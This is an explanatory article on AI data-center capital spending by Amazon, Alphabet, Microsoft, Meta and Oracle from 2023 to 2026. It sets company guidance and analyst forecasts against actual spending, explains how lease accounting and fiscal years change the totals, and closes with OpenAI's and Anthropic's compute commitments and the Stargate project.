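# AI data-center capital spending from 2023 to 2026 compared with earlier forecasts

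## What counts as capital expenditure and how forecasts of it are scored

AI data centers are large buildings where companies train and run artificial intelligence models on specialized chips, supported by networking, power and cooling equipment. A handful of American companies, called hyperscalers because they run computing at the largest scale, pay for much of this construction. The four biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta, and many counts include Oracle as a fifth. The four biggest spent about $155 billion on long-lived assets in 2023. By July 2026, they planned to spend more than $735 billion that year, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of their spending.

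Most earlier forecasts were far lower than actual spending. Measuring the gap takes care because, even for 2025, a completed year, published totals range from $359 billion to more than $500 billion, depending on what their compilers count.

### Capital expenditure and depreciation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it expects to use for several years, such as buildings, servers and chips. A company pays for these assets when it buys them, but its accounts spread the cost over their useful life, whereas wages and electricity reduce profit in the year the company uses them. The part of an asset's cost charged against profit each year is called depreciation. For example, a company that buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years pays $6 billion at once but reports a cost of $1 billion a year. Microsoft gave investors the same six-year figure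 for its cloud hardware in January 2026.

A company can therefore report large profits while spending most of its cash on property and equipment. Amazon had net income of $77.7 billion in 2025. Its operating cash flow, the cash the business generated before paying for investment, was $139.5 billion, and it spent $128.3 billion of that on property and equipment. This left free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus cash capex, of $11.2 billion.

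Data centers require capital expenditure because the owner has to build and equip them before they can serve customers. S&P Global (2026) cites capital costs of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt of capacity (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Processors account for the larger share of the spending. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft put about two thirds of its capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest into assets it expects to earn money from for 15 years or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a similar split in the growth of Microsoft's property and equipment, with 57% coming from computing equipment and 39% from buildings.

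Companies can also lease. A finance lease is a long lease that the accounts treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and stays out of capex. Purchase commitments are contracts to buy equipment, capacity or energy in the future, and they stay out of capex until the company takes delivery. Capex also excludes leases that have not yet begun. iTnews' *AI data centre race builds US$1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* put these leases at $1.09 trillion for the five companies.

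### Guidance and consensus

Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend in a coming period, often given as a range. In January 2026, Meta (2026) gave a range of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Microsoft had usually given guidance one quarter at a time. It gave its first estimate for a full calendar year, $190 billion, in the spring of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in China Daily, *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026).

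A consensus estimate is the average or median of the forecasts that brokerage analysts publish about a company. Analysts expected Microsoft to spend $36.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and it spent $37.5 billion, according to Oninvest's *Microsoft increased spending on AI hardware to a new record*.

Guidance is an unusual forecast because the company making it also decides how much to spend. Companies still miss their guidance because plans change, chip prices move, and a large lease that starts a few weeks late can shift billions of dollars from one quarter to the next.

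### How each company counts

The five companies define capex differently. Epoch AI compared their practices with their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet and Oracle report only the cash they pay for property and equipment. Meta adds principal repayments on finance leases. Microsoft adds the full value of finance leases that start in the period, plus equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Amazon gives guidance for cash capex, and deducts proceeds from equipment sales and incentives from capex when it calculates free cash flow.

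For a ten-year finance lease on a $10 billion data center, Microsoft would record $10 billion of capex at the start. Meta would record about $1 billion a year as it repaid the lease, and Alphabet and Oracle would record no capex.

Meta reported capital expenditure of $72.2 billion for 2025, made up of $69.7 billion of purchases and $2.5 billion of lease principal. Meta adds the two because together they represent the property and equipment it needs, however it finances them. Leases are a much larger share of Microsoft's total. Its capital expenditure of $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 included $29.9 billion of cash payments and $6.7 billion of finance leases. The remaining $0.9 billion is presumably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for.

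Amazon's accounts for 2025 show how much a company's total depends on what is counted. Its cash purchases were $131.8 billion. Deducting $3.5 billion of sales proceeds and incentives gives the $128.3 billion used in its free cash flow calculation. Adding $2.9 billion of new finance leases to the purchases gives $134.7 billion. Also adding the disclosed $10.2 billion increase in equipment Amazon had acquired but not yet paid for, which is roughly Microsoft's method, gives close to $145 billion.

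To get a consistent series for estimating a growth rate, Epoch AI ignores the companies' headline numbers and uses their filings to add cash payments for property and equipment to the full value of new finance leases. Meta and Oracle do not report new finance leases under the standard label, so Epoch AI infers them from changes in other entries and may undercount them. It leaves out operating leases altogether. To assess whether the companies can pay for their construction out of income, Epoch AI uses cash payments alone, because a finance lease takes little cash at signing.

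Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease also depends on how long the company assumes the asset will last. Under US accounting rules, a lease is usually a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) extended the useful life it assumes for data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, so a 15-year lease that would have covered a building's whole assumed life now covers only 60% of it. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which are not counted in capex. The company cut its expected capex for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion but said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

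### Which companies, which months, which spending

Analysts also disagree about which companies are hyperscalers. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* covers four and notes that Morgan Stanley has identified 11 and the market researcher Synergy Research 21. Synergy put hyperscalers' capital spending at $142 billion for the third quarter of 2025 (Wolfenden, 2025, *Hyperscale Operator Capex Hits $142 Billion in Q3, Synergy Reports*), while Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) counted $114 billion for the four companies alone. The fifth company in "the big five" is often Oracle, but Otto (2026) used Apple in *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*.

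The companies' fiscal years also differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, while the other three follow the calendar year. Microsoft spent $145.3 billion including leases in fiscal 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), compared with $118 billion in calendar 2025. The figures are $27 billion apart even though the two periods share six months. Analysts can regroup Microsoft's quarters into calendar years because they match calendar quarters. Oracle's quarters don't match, so Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, and September to November 2025 becomes the fourth quarter. The $50 billion of annual capex that Channel Dive reported for Oracle in December 2025 is also for a year ending in May.

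Some published totals mix calendar-year and fiscal-year figures without adjustment. LPL Financial's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* set calendar-year guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta beside a consensus estimate of about $105 billion for Microsoft's fiscal year to June 2026. That estimate probably also excluded leases, since it was far below the $145.3 billion Microsoft later reported.

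Amazon's capex pays for warehouses, delivery trucks and a satellite network as well as data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion Amazon spent in 2025, or 72%. Counting the whole sum therefore overstates data-center spending by nearly $40 billion. The overstatement is shrinking as a share of the total, since AWS made up 88% of Amazon's capex in the second quarter of 2026.

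No company reports how much of its capex goes to AI, so every figure for AI alone is an estimate. Jordan Chalfin and Michael Pugh, analysts at the credit research firm CreditSights, put the share at about 75% of the five companies' 2026 capex. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) instead subtracts each hyperscaler's 2022 capex from its 2026 capex, on the view that nearly all the increase has gone to AI. It then adds spending by other public companies, private firms and companies outside the United States. Where it can, it also removes finance leases, because a firm that buys chips and the hyperscaler that leases them may both report the chips as capex, which would count them twice. The result is about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The consensus for hyperscaler capex, $794 billion,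 lies between those two figures.

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

The lowest commonly quoted total for 2025 is $410 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* took from the Financial Times. Platformonomics has $416 billion for the same four companies: $134.7 billion for Amazon, $118 billion for Microsoft, $91.5 billion for Alphabet and $72.2 billion for Meta. Replacing its Amazon figure with the $128.3 billion that Amazon uses to calculate free cash flow gives $410.0 billion, so the gap of about $6 billion is very likely Amazon's sales proceeds and incentives plus its new finance leases.

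The step to $443 billion comes mainly from Oracle. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) gives that total as an estimate for five companies, made in November before the year ended. The February update, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), implies about $450 billion for 2025, which would leave about $34 billion for Oracle if Chalfin and Pugh count the other four companies as Platformonomics does. They may not, since their 2024 total with Oracle is only $5 billion above the Platformonomics total without it.

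Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* covers the same five companies but counts every new finance lease at full value. This raises the figures for companies that report only cash or lease repayments. Some of the remaining difference is rounding, since "nearing half a trillion" is approximate.

Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) quoted a lower Bloomberg calculation of $359 billion for the four companies. Excluding leases would not lower the total that far, because cash payments alone come to roughly $380 billion. Using Microsoft's fiscal year might account for the remaining difference. MTN Consulting reported $507 billion for a larger group that includes the cloud company CoreWeave and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi.

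| Total for 2025 | Source | Companies | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $359 billion | Axios | The four | Uncertain; lower than cash payments alone |
| $383 billion | Otto | The four and Apple | Consensus from before the year-end results |
| $410 billion | Tom's Hardware | The four | Amazon net of sales and incentives, without new leases |
| $416 billion | Platformonomics | The four | Amazon's gross purchases plus new leases |
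| $443 billion | Chalfin and Pugh | The four and Oracle | Oracle; an estimate made in November 2025 |
| Nearing $500 billion | Epoch AI | The four and Oracle | All new finance leases at full value |
| $507 billion | MTN Consulting | A larger group | More companies |

### Scoring a forecast

The forecast error is the difference between actual spending and the forecast, as a share of the forecast:

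forecast error = (actual spending − forecast) ÷ forecast

A positive error means the forecast was too low. Microsoft forecast capex of $30 billion for the quarter to September 2025 and spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). The error is 4.9 ÷ 30, or +16%. For the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, an error of about −10%. Because "more than $50 billion" is a floor, the shortfall against what the company expected was probably somewhat larger. When guidance is a range, the error is usually measured from the midpoint, which is $125 billion for Meta's January 2026 range.

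The formula gives a larger error when a forecast is too low than when it is too high by the same factor. If spending is double the forecast, the error is +100%, but if spending is half the forecast, the error is −50%. The error cannot go below −100% when a forecast is too high, but it has no upper limit when a forecast is too low, so a few very low forecasts can dominate an average.

An error also means little without the date of the forecast. A forecast identified by when it was made is called a vintage. Chalfin and Pugh projected 2026 capex for the five companies at about $600 billion in November 2025, $620 billion in January 2026 and $750 billion in February, after the companies had issued new guidance. If actual spending were $750 billion, the November vintage would have an error of +25% and the February vintage an error of zero. Later vintages are easier to get right because more of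 the year's spending has already been reported. When Chalfin and Pugh published their 2025 estimate, the four largest companies had already reported results for three quarters of that year.

A forecast and its outcome also have to cover the same companies and use the same definition of capital expenditure, or the error can have the wrong sign. Chalfin and Pugh's estimate of $443 billion for 2025 was about 2% lower than the roughly $450 billion they later implied for that year, but it would look 6% too high against the $416 billion total for four companies. The same problem can occur with a single company. FactSet (2026) notes that Microsoft's guidance is higher than the consensus partly because the guidance includes finance leases, so a forecast that covers only cash spending can look too low even if the analyst misjudged nothing.

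The problem also affects growth rates. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and Platformonomics both give $416 billion for 2025, but for 2024 Vanguard gives $241 billion and Platformonomics gives $251 billion. Growth in 2025 was therefore 73% by Vanguard's figures and 66% by Platformonomics's.

Microsoft's lease change will distort the 2026 scores in the same way. When it reported its September-quarter results, the company expected to spend about $170 billion in the calendar year. If it does, its original estimate of $190 billion will have an error of −11%. About $15 billion of that $20 billion shortfall would come from moving leases out of capex. Against the restated estimate of $175 billion, the error would be −3%.

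## Reported spending and company guidance, 2023 to 2026

Spending by the four largest hyperscalers barely changed in 2023, then grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. In October 2026, their guidance for the year totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, about 75% more than they spent in 2025.

The table below uses Platformonomics' method, which includes finance leases at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The company figures for 2023 and 2024 are approximate because they are calculated backwards from 2025 using Platformonomics' growth rates. Amazon's figures for 2023 and 2026 are each year's total minus the other three companies' figures.

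| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 179 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 132 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 118 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 515 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

### 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the companies' total spending stayed roughly flat in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, increased its capex by 45%, while Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut theirs. Alphabet already ran data centers around the world, but according to Platformonomics, it took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up construction noticeably.

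Meta's capital spending in 2023 was $28.1 billion, 23% less than the midpoint of its first guidance. In October 2022 the company expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion. It lowered the top of the range to $37 billion in November, then cut the range to $30 billion to $33 billion in February 2023 and to $27 billion to $30 billion in July.

Meta attributed the February cut to a switch to a cheaper data-center design that could handle both AI and other work. In July it cited savings on non-AI servers, along with delays in projects and equipment deliveries that moved some spending into 2024. Part of the forecast error therefore came from postponed spending, which added to the 2024 total.

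In 2024 the error went from negative to positive, as Meta spent $39.2 billion, 21% more than the midpoint of its first guidance. That guidance, from October 2023, was $30 billion to $35 billion, and Meta raised one or both ends of the range four times. The other three companies began 2024 without giving a dollar figure for the calendar year, so there is no comparable error for them. Meta's spending grew by 40%, Alphabet's by 63% and Microsoft's by 83%, while capex at Amazon's cloud business doubled.

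### 2025

In February 2025, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $75 billion for the year, 43% more than the $52.5 billion it spent in 2024. It raised the forecast to $85 billion in July and to between $91 billion and $93 billion in October, according to TrendForce's *Hyperscalers Ramp Up Capex Amid AI Boom, Risks Lurk* (2025). It spent $91.5 billion in 2025, 74% more than in 2024.

Amazon's spending projection for 2025 rose during the summer from about $100 billion to an implied $118 billion. The company described its second-quarter spending of $31.4 billion as "reasonably representative" of the remaining quarters, and adding two such quarters to the first half gives $118 billion. In October it raised its projection to $125 billion, as Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* (2025) reported. By then it had spent $89.9 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025),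 which left about $35 billion for the fourth quarter. Amazon spent about $38 billion in that quarter and $128.3 billion in the year.

Meta first forecast capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 and spent $72.2 billion, just above the top of its October guidance range. The three companies' first forecasts for 2025 totaled about $238 billion, and they spent $292 billion, 23% more.

Microsoft gave no dollar figure for the calendar year, but it twice forecast slower capex growth and then reversed the forecast. In late 2024 it slowed construction, gave up gigawatts of planned leases and told investors that capex growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later, according to Platformonomics. In July 2025 it again expected slower growth, this time for the fiscal year to June 2026, but in October it said growth would exceed the previous year's 58%, according to Platformonomics.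 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, explained the change by saying, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," according to Directions on Microsoft. Microsoft spent more than $145 billion in the fiscal year, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026), and growth came to about 64%.

Oracle raised its guidance faster than any of the four companies. In June 2025 it expected to spend about $25 billion in the fiscal year ending May 2026. It raised that forecast to about $35 billion in September and about $50 billion in December. Oracle is not in the tables because its fiscal year is different.

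Meta's capex total became less complete in October 2025, when the company moved a large data center in Louisiana into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta pays 20% of the remaining construction cost, but its finance chief said it would record those payments as other investing cash flows, outside capex. By October 2026, Meta owned 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, according to Platformonomics. If Meta had built them alone, its capex and guidance would have been higher.

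### 2026

LPL Financial noted that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon gave their first spending figures for 2026 within about a week of each other. Amazon's was the largest. It expected to invest about $200 billion across the whole company, including in robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips.

Platformonomics put the total for the four companies at more than $640 billion in January, including an outside estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) gave its own figure of roughly $190 billion in April, and a lease change lowered this to about $175 billion. The total for the four rose to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, and the top of the range fell to $740 billion in October. Without the lease change, the July total would have been $735 billion to $760 billion.

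Without Microsoft, the rise is smaller but easier to interpret. The midpoints of the other three companies' 2026 guidance added up to $505 billion at the start of the year and $560 billion in October, an increase of 11%. Over the same months of 2025, the three companies raised their combined guidance for that year by 21%. So far, the first guidance for 2026 has been more accurate than the first guidance for 2025.

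The October total fell because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion to about $170 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Hood said some capacity from outside suppliers had arrived late (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft had already fallen about $5 billion short of its forecast for the September quarter. It expected the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply.

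The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so the guidance implies another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter.

That total is close to the third quarter's, but the implied changes at individual companies are large. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, or 23% to 42% more than in the third quarter. Meta would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion, at least 41% more. Microsoft would have to spend about $52 billion, which is consistent with its forecast of more than $50 billion.

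To stay within its guidance of $220 billion, Amazon would have to spend less cash in the fourth quarter than in the third, unless its third-quarter finance leases came to about $17 billion or more. The guidance covers only cash capex. Amazon spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and $53.1 billion in the second, leaving $123.7 billion for the second half. Platformonomics counts $78.7 billion for the third quarter, but that includes finance leases. Amazon may well exceed its guidance, as it did in 2025.

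Guidance issued in October came within 3% of actual spending for Meta in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and for Alphabet and Amazon in 2025. Errors of that size would put the 2026 total between about $710 billion and $750 billion.

The next table gives the full-year guidance in billions of dollars. The 2026 errors compare the first guidance with the October guidance and are provisional. Amazon's 2025 outcome is the net cash figure, which matches its guidance.

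| Company and year | First guidance | Later guidance | Outcome | Error of first guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2023 | 34–39 (October 2022) | 34–37 (November); 30–33 (February); 27–30 (July); 27–29 (October) | 28.1 | −23% |
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 (October 2023) | 30–37 (February); 35–40 (April); 37–40 (July); 38–40 (October) | 39.2 | +21% |
| Alphabet 2025 | 75 (February) | 85 (July); 91–93 (October) | 91.5 | +22% |
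| Amazon 2025 | About 100 (February) | 118 (July); 125 (October) | 128.3 | +28% |
| Meta 2025 | 60–65 (January) | 64–72 (April); 66–72 (July); 70–72 (October) | 72.2 | +16% |
| Alphabet 2026 | 175–185 (February) | 195–205 (by July) | Not yet known | +11% |
| Amazon 2026 | 200 (February) | 220 (July) | Not yet known | +10% |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 (January) | 130–145 (by July); 135–145 (October) | Not yet known | +12% |
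| Microsoft 2026 | 190 (April) | 175 (July, after the lease change); 170 (October) | Not yet known | −11%, or −3% allowing for the lease change |

### How companies set guidance

A year's capex combines two kinds of spending with very different lead times. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described both on the company's July 2026 call (transcribed by VectorShift, 2026). Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers there. It usually buys the servers and networking equipment only a few months before putting them into service, when it can already see much of the demand. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," Jassy said.

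Most of the spending goes to equipment. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, and the rest into data centers. Microsoft put about two thirds of its capital spending into short-lived assets in the June quarter and three quarters in the September quarter. When a company gives its first guidance in January or February, it has usually decided which buildings it will finish that year but has yet to order much of the equipment for the second half.

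Planned spending can therefore rise or fall during the year. Asked in July what would happen if the industry had overbuilt, Hood told analysts that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, the largest part of its capex, and change the timing of much of its construction. When Alphabet gave its October 2025 range, it warned that the timing of cash payments could also shift the reported number.

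### Why guidance rose during the year

One explanation is that customers sign large contracts after a company has set its budget. In October 2025, Microsoft tied higher spending on processors to accelerating demand and a growing balance of contracted revenue it had yet to deliver, in a statement quoted by Platformonomics. Alphabet raised its 2025 guidance in a year when its cloud business signed more billion-dollar deals in nine months than in the previous two years combined, according to TrendForce.

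The explanation fits Amazon in 2026 less well. By July its cloud business had a backlog of $496 billion in signed contracts, about two and a half times the level a year earlier, and Jassy said Amazon's capex projections took the backlog into account. Yet Amazon attributed its whole increase for 2026 to component prices. The new contracts probably matter more for later years, since customers had already reserved most of the capacity Amazon planned to add in 2027.

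Customer contracts also can't explain much of the increase at Meta, which raised its guidance in 2024, 2025 and 2026 but had no cloud business comparable to those of the other three companies. In October 2025, Meta said its own computing needs had grown, "including versus our own expectations last quarter."

Executives most often point to demand that exceeds capacity. Alphabet said in October 2025 that supply would stay tight through 2026. Microsoft first expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026, and later until at least the end of the year. Jassy said Amazon would be short of capacity in 2026 and probably in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026).

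A shortage explains why spending is high, but by itself it doesn't explain why guidance is too low, because the companies knew about the shortage when they made their plans and could have allowed for it. A shortage can also reduce spending, since a company can't install chips in a building without electricity. Amazon named power as a possible bottleneck for the industry in October 2025, and Microsoft's cut a year later resulted from late deliveries.

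The shortage pushes spending above plan when supply improves unexpectedly, because customers are already waiting for any capacity the company can add. Microsoft's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. In the year to June, it cut the time it took to put new AI chips into use after delivery by nearly 50% in its largest regions. Hood said in April that Microsoft could overcome its physical limits, and much of the extra spending she announced was for processors and storage that the company could install quickly.

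Companies may also deliberately set their initial guidance low because investors punish a missed target more than a raised one. Executives have little reason to admit this, so it has to be inferred from what they did and how investors reacted. LPL Financial said that spending too little could suggest weak confidence in AI, while spending too much could hurt shareholders.

Share prices offer little evidence that raising guidance is the safer choice. Microsoft's and Meta's shares both fell in October 2025 after the companies forecast higher spending, although Meta also reported a tax charge of nearly $16 billion. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast and its shares rose about 4% in extended trading, helped by strong growth in its cloud business. Amazon's shares gained 9% after it raised its guidance in July 2026, but it also reported its fastest cloud growth in 18 quarters. In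 each case, investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once.

The errors are also evidence against the idea that companies consistently start with low guidance. Meta's first figure for 2023 was too high, and Microsoft's first figure for 2026 was slightly too high even after allowing for the lease change. The companies may still have been cautious in their early guidance for 2025, when all three first figures were at least 16% too low. A simpler explanation is that managers expected growth to slow and it didn't. Microsoft stated that expectation openly in its July 2025 guidance and abandoned it three months later.

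### Higher prices and more equipment

Some of the 2026 increase came from higher equipment prices. Amazon raised its estimate from $200 billion to $220 billion in July because of higher memory costs, according to Fortune (2026). CRN attributed the change to higher prices for data-center components, including memory. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy also named hard drives and solid-state drives. If Amazon's purchasing plans did not change, the additional $20 billion did not add capacity.

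Microsoft disclosed an even larger effect, with higher component prices accounting for about $25 billion of its $190 billion April estimate. Hood gave the price effect separately to help analysts judge how much more equipment the company was buying. She also expected higher component prices to add about $5 billion to spending in the June quarter, when total capex rose about $9 billion from the previous quarter.

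Without these sums, Amazon's cash capex would rise by 56% in 2026 instead of 71%. Microsoft's capex, using the April estimate and definition, would rise by 40% instead of 61%.

The two disclosures total $45 billion. The four companies' October guidance, using Microsoft's April definition, is about $330 billion above their 2025 spending, so the disclosed price rises account for about 14% of the increase. That share is a minimum because it leaves out Alphabet and Meta, which buy many of the same components. If price rises made up the same share of their budgets as at Amazon and Microsoft, about 11%, the total for all four companies would be roughly $80 billion, or a quarter of the increase. The total could be higher still, because Amazon's $20 billion counts only price rises not included in its February plan.

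Prices account for a larger share of the revisions made during the year. From the start of 2026 to July, the four-company total rose by about $100 billion, using a consistent definition. The disclosed $45 billion is more than 40% of that, assuming January's outside estimate for Microsoft did not already include higher component prices. Much of the error in the early 2026 figures may therefore have come from misjudging prices. In 2025, by contrast, the companies mostly attributed their increases to demand.

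Long contracts help explain why higher prices raised spending instead of reducing purchases. Jassy said Amazon sells most of its AI capacity at fixed prices, on contracts of at least five years. A company with such contracts still has to buy the servers when memory becomes more expensive, and can pass on the extra cost only in new contracts. Microsoft again cited higher memory and storage costs in October, when it said its spending would accelerate in the first half of 2027.

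## Spending plans announced by AI laboratories

AI laboratories have announced much larger sums than any cloud company's annual guidance. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed $900.9 billion of commitments in November 2026. Most of this money is rent the laboratories expect to pay, over many years, for computers that other companies buy, so little of it is the laboratories' own capital expenditure.

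By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed contracts for far more capacity than their suppliers had finished building. OpenAI had sharply cut its planned total spending and then raised it.

### What a headline figure can include

The largest sums are usually multi-year contracts for computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. These are face values, and some are maximums that the customer may never reach. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion with Oracle over five years and $250 billion with Microsoft. According to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI has not disclosed when it will spend the Microsoft money, so outsiders cannot assign it to particular years.

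Other headline figures are amounts that a partner plans, or only hopes, to spend. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. The planned investment became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

### Following a dollar from OpenAI to Oracle

Suppose OpenAI signs a contract to pay Oracle $1 for computing power. Oracle adds the dollar to its backlog of signed contracts, then spends 60 cents on chips and other equipment, which it records as capex. Once the data center opens, OpenAI pays the dollar in installments, and Oracle uses part of it to recover the cost of the equipment. Adding OpenAI's commitment to Oracle's capex gives $1.60, which counts the 60 cents twice.

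At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. A tally that added Oracle's and OpenAI's spending together would therefore count the same chips twice. The site is part of OpenAI's Stargate project, so including Stargate's announced $500 billion would count them a third time.

The payments also fall in different years. Oracle has to buy equipment before OpenAI can use it, while OpenAI pays over the life of the contract. Anthropic likewise pays its cloud suppliers only as they deliver capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

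Some of the laboratories' projects do not appear in any hyperscaler's capital spending. Vantage Data Centers, a developer, is building a Texas campus for OpenAI. A separate financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A spending total that left out the laboratories' projects would miss these assets, but one that added the full value of their contracts would count other assets twice. The safest method is to count each building and chip under the company that owns it.

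### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture to build data centers over four years. OpenAI committed to securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. That September, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites, which brought the total to nearly 7 gigawatts, and said it was on course to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

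OpenAI missed that earlier deadline by a few months but beat the original one by years. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published by OpenAI in late April, announced that the company had passed 10 gigawatts. It had added 3 of them in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It therefore had only about 7 gigawatts at the end of January.

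These gigawatts are signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and building the capacity takes longer than signing for it. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already running in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but in August 2026 it still led the state's active data-center construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle totaled 6 gigawatts by September 2026. 鲍 and 张 reported that most of that was still in development, so less than 3 gigawatts was in service.

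Vantage's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was well under construction in October 2026. The state did not approve a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for it until November, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit covered less than half the power the campus needs.

Spending on Stargate has probably also fallen behind an even pace, which would be $125 billion a year for four years to reach $500 billion. Oracle, which supplies the largest share of the capacity, forecast capital spending for all its customers of about $50 billion in the year to May 2026 and about $70 billion in the following year. Developers and other cloud companies also pay for part of Stargate, but they would have had to spend more than $50 billion a year to keep it on an even pace.

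Stargate's progress can't be measured exactly because OpenAI now uses the name for all its data-center plans, according to Bloomberg. The list of projects also keeps changing. The Decoder reported that an expansion in Texas had fallen through and that OpenAI had paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, as much capacity as Stargate's whole original target (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

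### OpenAI's changing total

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had committed to spending $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to CGTN (2026). OpenAI's revenue that year was $13 billion. In February 2026 the company told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). That is 57% less than the $1.4 trillion Altman had announced.

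The real cut was probably smaller than the difference between the two figures, because they measure different things. The first was the price of a quantity of capacity, with the spending due "in the coming years," while the $600 billion was OpenAI's own planned spending on compute through 2030. The first figure works out at $47 billion per gigawatt, close to Stargate's $50 billion, which suggests it was an estimate of the cost of building and equipping the sites, whoever paid. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have made a smaller total attractive.

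By July 2026 OpenAI had again raised the amount it expected to spend by 2030, from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (东方财富网, 2026), a report on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney, attributed the increase to new cloud contracts and to OpenAI's efforts to build more data centers itself after Stargate went badly. One of these data centers is a $20 billion project in Georgia, according to *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026). Buildings and chips that OpenAI owns would count as its own capital spending.

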